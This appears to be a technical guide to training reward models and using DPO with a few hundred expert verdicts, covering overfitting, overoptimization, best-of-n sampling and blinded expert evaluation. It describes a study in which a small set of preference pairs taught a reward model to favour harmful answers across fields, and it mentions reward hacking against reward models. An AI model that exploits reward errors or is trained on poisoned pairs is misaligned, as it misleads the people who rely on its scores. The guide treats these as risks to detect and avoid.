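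The example team can still apply this principle by repeating the five-group check described earlier on the 180 random comparisons on everyday advice. It trains with the corrected loss at each of a few weights, say 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and measures the average loss on the expert verdicts left out. This takes 20 training runs and no expert time. The average loss is a better criterion than the number of correct predictions because it also reflects small changes in confidence. With 180 verdicts, though, a small difference between weights is weak evidence. When results are that close, the team should choose the smaller weight, and zero unless another weight is clearly better.

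## Training on few expert judgments and checking the result

The example team now has 400 expert verdicts to train on. For testing, it still has the 100 held-out pairs and the 150 judgments for the final check. Computing time costs little compared with expert verdicts at $62.50 each, so the team can try several ways of training, but it can afford only one thorough expert test of the result.

### What small expert datasets have achieved

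For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) worked for about a year with seven scholars of Islamic ethics, theology and law. The scholars wrote or approved about 2,800 answers, and the researchers paired good answers with rejected ones to make 5,386 preference pairs. The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model: a baseline without the new data, one with the answers, and one with both the answers and the pairs. Three senior scholars compared the versions blind on 150 new prompts. They preferred the version trained on the answers in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. When they compared the two versions trained on the new data, they preferred the one with pairs in 28.0% of judgments and the one without them in 20.9%, a much smaller gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166).

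The model had little new to learn from the pairs, because in 91% of them the preferred answer came from an expert, and the model had probably seen most of those answers in the previous stage. The pairs also made up less than 3% of the 195,000 used for DPO. The scholars hardly agreed on which version was better (kappa of 0.04). The result suggests that a team with good expert-written answers should train on those first, though it doesn't rule out a benefit from preference training.

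Savage, Ma and colleagues found a larger benefit in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025). They fine-tuned two models on correct answers, then trained them further with DPO on the same answers paired with wrong ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Missed cases and false alarms both lower F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Task | Training examples | Before training | Correct answers only | With DPO |
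|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing urinary tract infections (F1) | 300 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Open-ended medical exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7% | 28% | 36% |

A strict rule defined the infections, and the model learned it from 300 correct answers alone. The criteria for sorting messages were vaguer, and pairing each correct answer with a wrong one helped. Mistral 7B, the other model, also gained from DPO on the exam questions and on choosing who should answer, but not on urgency. All three of these tasks have short answers with one right label, so the wrong half of each pair took no extra work to produce. Verdicts on two long pieces of medical advice are noisier, and a model will learn less from 400 of them than from 400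 such labels.

DPO may also improve a model less than its training curve suggests. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a medical model with about 0.1 billion parameters. DPO sharply widened the gap between the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers but changed its accuracy only slightly.

### Starting from general preferences or from nothing

A reward model can start as an ordinary language model or as one already trained on general preferences. *GRAM* (2025) tested the second approach by adapting a general reward model to two tasks. After training on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, the model performed about as well as one trained on 92,000. It also consistently did better than ordinary language models trained on the same small datasets.

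But general preference data already cover summaries well, and expert standards may be quite different. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. On test pairs from the same collection, a general reward model that scores 93% on a standard benchmark matched the experts 54% of the time. The paper's best overall model, which had no earlier preference training, matched them 73% of the time. It scored 51% on a set of ordinary users' votes, no better than chance, so training on professional writers' edits didn't enable it to predict those users' preferences.

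The example team can find out which case it is in by running a general reward model on its first 300 training pairs. If the model agrees with the experts on 65% of them, it is a good starting point. If it agrees on about half, the team loses little by starting from an ordinary language model.

### How many weights to train

The last layer of a reward model is a weighted sum of features, like the one used for active selection. According to the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, a Llama or Mistral model with 7 billion parameters supplies 4,096 features. With 400 verdicts and 4,096 weights, the last layer can normally reproduce every verdict exactly, even if the team had labelled the pairs by tossing a coin, so a perfect score on the training data is not evidence of learning. The team has to restrain the weights, either by penalising their size or by stopping training early.

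Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, which changes billions. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. *JudgePanel* (2026) recommends LoRA for specializing an automated rater with 200 to 500 human-labelled examples, because it helps preserve the rater's general abilities. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports clear gains in some fields from combining a similar adapter with freezing the model's lower layers, but doesn't test the two measures separately.

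Chakrabarty and colleagues got their best result, 74% across their five test sets, by fully fine-tuning a small model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a form of LoRA reached at most 70%. The two models also differed in design and in how they learned from the pairs, so LoRA may not be the reason for the lower score. The example team can begin by training only the last layer, then try LoRA, and keep LoRA only if it predicts left-out expert verdicts better.

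### A reward model or DPO

The team can test a reward model before using it to change the policy, and discard it if it fails. DPO changes the policy directly, and its results depend heavily on its settings. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO reached the highest win rate for an 8-billion-parameter model, 64.5%, but only with a carefully chosen $\beta$. Savage and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates, and chose among them on development sets of 100 to 200 examples. If all twelve combinations had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 7 points too high on 100 examples by luck.

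A small set of preference pairs can teach a reward model to favour harmful answers almost every time. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) used 1,000 pairs from a single field to train Llama 3.1 8B to favour such answers, both as a reward model and with DPO. After training on medical pairs, the reward model favoured the harmful answer in 99% of medical test pairs and 97% of legal ones. DPO on the same pairs raised the share from 16% to 69% for medical pairs and from 15% to 70% for legal ones. The measures differ, because a reward model outputs its score directly, whereas the researchers had to infer the DPO model's preference from the probabilities of the two answers. When the starting model was Qwen3-8B, DPO never raised the share above 49%.

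Although no expert team would label its data this way, the experiment shows that a small, consistent dataset on one subject can change a reward model's scores on others. If the five experts share a mistaken habit about doses, that habit may affect advice unrelated to drugs. The team should use the reward model only on the kinds of prompts its experts judged.

For the example, a reward model is the better first choice. DPO becomes a good option later if the team wants to build the improvement into the policy.

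### Allowing for wrong labels and uncertain scores

The experts are right about 82% of the time. The simplest way to allow for this is label smoothing, which uses the graded loss introduced for automated raters with $q = 0.82$ for every chosen answer. That loss is lowest when the chosen answer leads by

$$\log\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.5$$

points. The ordinary loss has no such limit, so training keeps widening the gap, including on pairs where the expert slipped. The drawback is that the model also can't become very confident about pairs with an obvious winner.

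Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, address the possibility that the Bradley–Terry model itself is wrong. They train a second, more flexible preference model, then subtract its expected loss on the judged pairs from the main loss and add its expected loss on new pairs from the reference policy. These two terms cancel on average, so they add no bias, but they reduce the noise that comes from having judged those particular pairs. In an evaluation on a large public dataset of chat comparisons, their method's answers beat those of competing methods 77% to 81% of the time. With only 400 verdicts, though, the flexible model would be badly trained, and the theory does not guarantee a gain where the Bradley–Terry model is right.

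To guard against scores that the data don't support, the team trains an ensemble of several reward models and ranks answers by their average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another scores 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.2. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the first gets 1.7 and the second 1.2, so the first ranks higher. Active selection would send the second answer to an expert because its score is uncertain, but in training it is safer to avoid that answer.

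Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that supports this kind of pessimism. In that analysis, a policy trained on cautious scores can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting scores fails, as long as the data cover the right answers. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

### The rise and fall of true quality

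The standard picture of overoptimization comes from the simulation by Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model played the part of the human judges. As they optimized against a smaller reward model trained on its verdicts, the smaller model's score kept rising. The score from the simulated judge rose too, then peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the true score:

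$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO). In best-of-$n$ sampling, where the reward model picks one of $n$ answers, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. More training comparisons raised the true score and reduced overoptimization.

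Part of the effect is ordinary selection on noise. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the real share of any gain in the score is

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

When the two variances are equal, half of each extra point is real improvement. Noise of this kind would slow the improvement but could not reverse it. Since quality did fall, the optimization must also have reached answers on which the reward model made a more harmful kind of error.

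Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which is commonly used to limit over-optimization. It had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting policy, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their settings, but the result gives a team little reason to expect a stronger penalty to make up for a poor reward model.

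*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length, so keeping a model close to the reference policy doesn't protect against this shortcut.

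Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of dataset size. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule of Aouad and colleagues, described earlier, explained 99% of the variation among ten reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons, while a rule based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80%. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule still explained 95% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The evidence for small datasets is limited, since the smallest one covered only two prompts and allowed a single training step. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one.

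Their full limit on the useful KL divergence is $\log(1 + 2pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of judged answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For 400 comparisons, the limit is 6.7 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) if every judged answer is relevant, and 2.2 nats if 1% are.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy stays as it is. It writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward score. The resulting KL divergence is at most

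$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$, below both limits.

The expected benefit is easy to estimate if quality and scores are normally distributed. The table shows how often the experts would prefer the selected answer to a single ordinary one, given that they are right 82% of the time. The last two columns are for reward models that identify the better answer in 60% and 70% of random pairs.

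| Answers sampled | Largest KL divergence | Reward model right 60% of the time | Reward model right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 56% | 61% |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 60% | 68% |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 63% | 73% |

So even a mediocre reward model can produce a visible improvement. The figures for 64 answers are the least reliable, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the reward model scores too highly.

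Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this method with nine professional writers. They used language models to write 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, then discarded the versions that a reward model trained on expert edits scored below the draft. Three of the writers ranked each set of three texts, which contained the draft, a random remaining version and the top-scoring version. The average rank was 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the top-scoring version, where 1 is best. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the reward model's scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points.

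This is encouraging for a team with a few hundred judgments, although the writers' edits were unusually clean data. Nearly every edited version was better than its original, and each paragraph also had a quality score.

Best-of-16 sampling has practical advantages too. Every selected answer is one the old policy could have produced, the policy can't lose any abilities, and the team can switch the selection off in a minute. Sampling this way takes 16 times as much computing per answer. If that is too much for daily use, the team can fine-tune the policy on the selected answers or use DPO, but the new model needs its own tests. The limit of 1.8 nats doesn't apply to the new model, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain.

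### Checks before the experts return

The team runs the cheapest checks first, and any of them can stop the project before it spends its last 37.5 expert hours.

The check starts with the reward model's accuracy on the held-out set. Suppose the model picks the experts' choice in 50 of the 71 pairs where both experts agreed. That is 70%, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the model has clearly learned something. It should also beat simple baselines on the same pairs, such as always choosing the longer answer or using the general reward model without any expert data. If choosing the longer answer matches the experts on 48 of the 71, the model may have learned little from the 400 verdicts beyond a preference for length.

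Next, the team checks whether the model has learned the task or the habits of particular people. It trains on four experts' verdicts (about 320), tests on the fifth's (about 80), and repeats this until each expert has been left out once. For comparison, it does the same with five random groups of 80 verdicts. Suppose the model predicts 66% of verdicts correctly in the random groups but only 58% when the expert is new to it. If the two procedures give different predictions on 80 of the 400 comparisons, a gap of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be chance, so this model depends on having seen the particular expert. But if the person left out is the only cardiologist, the test also removes cardiology from the training data. The team should therefore look separately at subjects that several experts share.

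The third check is for lost abilities, and it matters most when the policy itself has changed. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, scores on general benchmarks collapsed, which shows how sudden the loss can be. If only one of the old and new models is correct on 100 of 1,000 test questions, a net loss of more than about 2 percentage points is probably real. Sencar and colleagues saw no broad decline on Arabic and English benchmarks, but their expert data were a small part of a large training mixture, which may have protected the model.

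Public benchmarks can also miss damage within the task. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained models on hospital records to recommend fertility treatment. DPO raised accuracy in choosing the treatment from 73.8% to 75.0%, but the share of initial diagnoses that at least partly matched the record fell from 87.5% to 41.3%. A team that measured only treatment choice would have seen only the improvement. The example team should test each part of the job separately, including parts that the preference data did not cover.

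### The final expert comparison

Old held-out pairs can't show whether the new answers are better, because neither answer in them came from the new policy. The KL divergence between the new and old policies roughly indicates how far apart they are. At 1.8 nats, a typical answer from the new policy is about six times as likely as it was under the old one. At 6 nats, it is about 400 times as likely, and the old pairs will contain almost nothing like it. The reward model's scores for such answers are mostly extrapolation.

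Automatic scores aren't enough either, because they can favor a model that experts like less. In the journal version of the infertility study, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained only on the hospital records with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The further-trained model had the better average on automatic measures. Two specialists then reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each plan. They picked the records-only model's plan as the best in 51.2% of reviews, the further-trained model's in 26.2% and the original physician's in 22.6%. The specialists agreed with each other only marginally, and the researchers call the finding exploratory.

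The example team picks 150 new prompts at random, generates one answer from the starting model and one from the improved version, and has one expert judge each pair. The prompts must not appear in the training data, and they shouldn't come from a search for the old model's failures. Sencar and colleagues had their scholars write 150 prompts after data collection had ended, and found that six still closely resembled a training prompt.

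Experts who know which answer came from the new model may rate it higher or lower for that reason. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), raters who knew the source of each answer scored a chemistry model slightly above human experts on creativity and reasoning. When raters didn't know the source, that lead disappeared, and they preferred the human work overall.

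Blinding should hide more than the model's name. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters also don't see training methods, automatic scores or which answer the automatic scorer preferred. They can declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. The team should also give both answers the same formatting. Even then, experts will soon recognize the new model if it opens every answer with the same phrase.

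If experts prefer the new model in 90 of 150 comparisons, its win rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 68%. At least 88 wins are needed to rule out an even split at the usual 5% level. The chance of getting at least 88 depends on how often these experts truly prefer the new model.

| True win rate | Chance of at least 88 wins in 150 |
|---|---|
| 55% | 21% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 65% | 96% |

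The test will therefore usually confirm a large improvement and miss a small one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also uses 150 blinded comparisons of a trained model with its starting version, and treats them only as supporting evidence. Ties widen the interval further. With 30 ties, 72 wins in the remaining 120 comparisons is still 60%, but the interval runs from 51% to 69%. Labels from an automated rater can narrow it a little if that rater agrees closely enough with the experts.

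The interval also applies only to these five experts. *PRISM-X* (2026) calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling participants instead of single verdicts, which accounts for differences between people. If win rates vary among experts across the profession with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for the profession grows from 8 points to about 12. It grows further because the team has to estimate that variation from five people. A 60% win rate would then not be clear evidence that the profession would prefer the new model.

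### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The reward score rises, but the expert win rate stays near 50% | Overoptimization, or a reward model that never learned the task | Sample fewer answers or return to an earlier version, then have experts judge some of the highest-scoring answers |
| Answers become longer | The reward model uses length as a shortcut | Balance the training pairs for length and compare answers of similar length |
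| One expert likes the new model far more than the others do | The model has learned that person's style | Limit that expert's share of the training data and settle the disagreement in the instructions |
| General or task-specific test scores fall | Training went too far or was too narrow | Use an adapter, take fewer steps, or mix in ordinary training data |
| Training loss falls, but predictions on left-out verdicts don't improve | The model is memorizing | Train fewer weights and stop earlier |

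The overall result can look good even when these signs are present. Suppose the new model wins 90 of 150 comparisons, and its answer is the longer one in 110 of them. It wins 72 of those 110, or 65%, but only 18 of the other 40, or 45%. The longer answers may contain advice that patients need, or the experts may, like the reward model, rate answers higher just for being longer. The team has to read the experts' notes on the decisive differences to find out. The team can't tell much from the model's win rate with each expert, because 30 judgments leave a margin of error of about 18 points.

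### When to buy more judgments and when to stop

The team should write its decision rule before the final check. In the example, the team adopts the new model if it wins at least 88 comparisons and the experts report no increase in major errors. If it wins 62 or fewer, the new model is worse, and the team keeps the old one. The team also keeps the old model if the new one wins 63 to 87, but that result is inconclusive. Even if experts find no dangerous errors in 150 new answers, the true rate could be as high as 2%, so a hospital would need a separate safety test.

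Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the new model is clearly ahead raises the chance of a false result. If the two models are equally good and the team applies the 5% test five times, once after every 30 judgments, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding a difference at some point. A team that wants the option to stop early should use a stricter limit at each check, about 1.6% for five checks.

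If the final check gives an unclear result, collecting more judgments to settle it is seldom worthwhile. Testing a win rate of 56% properly would take about 545 judgments, as calculated earlier, which is 395 more than the final check provides. The 99 expert hours needed for those extra judgments would usually be more useful for producing training data.

To find out whether more training data would help, the team can train on 100, 200 and 400 verdicts and compare accuracy on held-out verdicts. If accuracy is still rising at 400, buying another batch is reasonable. Another 400 verdicts would cost $25,000, and the theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests expecting only a modest improvement. Going from 400 to 800 comparisons raises the theory's upper limit on the gain by 5% if every judged answer is relevant to every prompt, and by 14% if one in a hundred is.

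If accuracy has levelled off, more verdicts of the same kind are a poor use of money. If the model predicts the verdicts of experts it was trained on well but those of new experts badly, the team should recruit new experts. If the model fails on one subject, the team should buy verdicts on that subject. If the experts disagree about the pairs the model gets wrong, the team should revise the instructions before anyone judges another pair.

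If the reward model does well on old pairs but the new policy's answers are disappointing, it is most useful to buy a batch of expert judgments on those new answers. The 150 judgments from the final check can start that batch, but the next version then needs a new final check with its own expert hours. A team that can't pay for both the batch and the new check should stop with the best version it has already tested.
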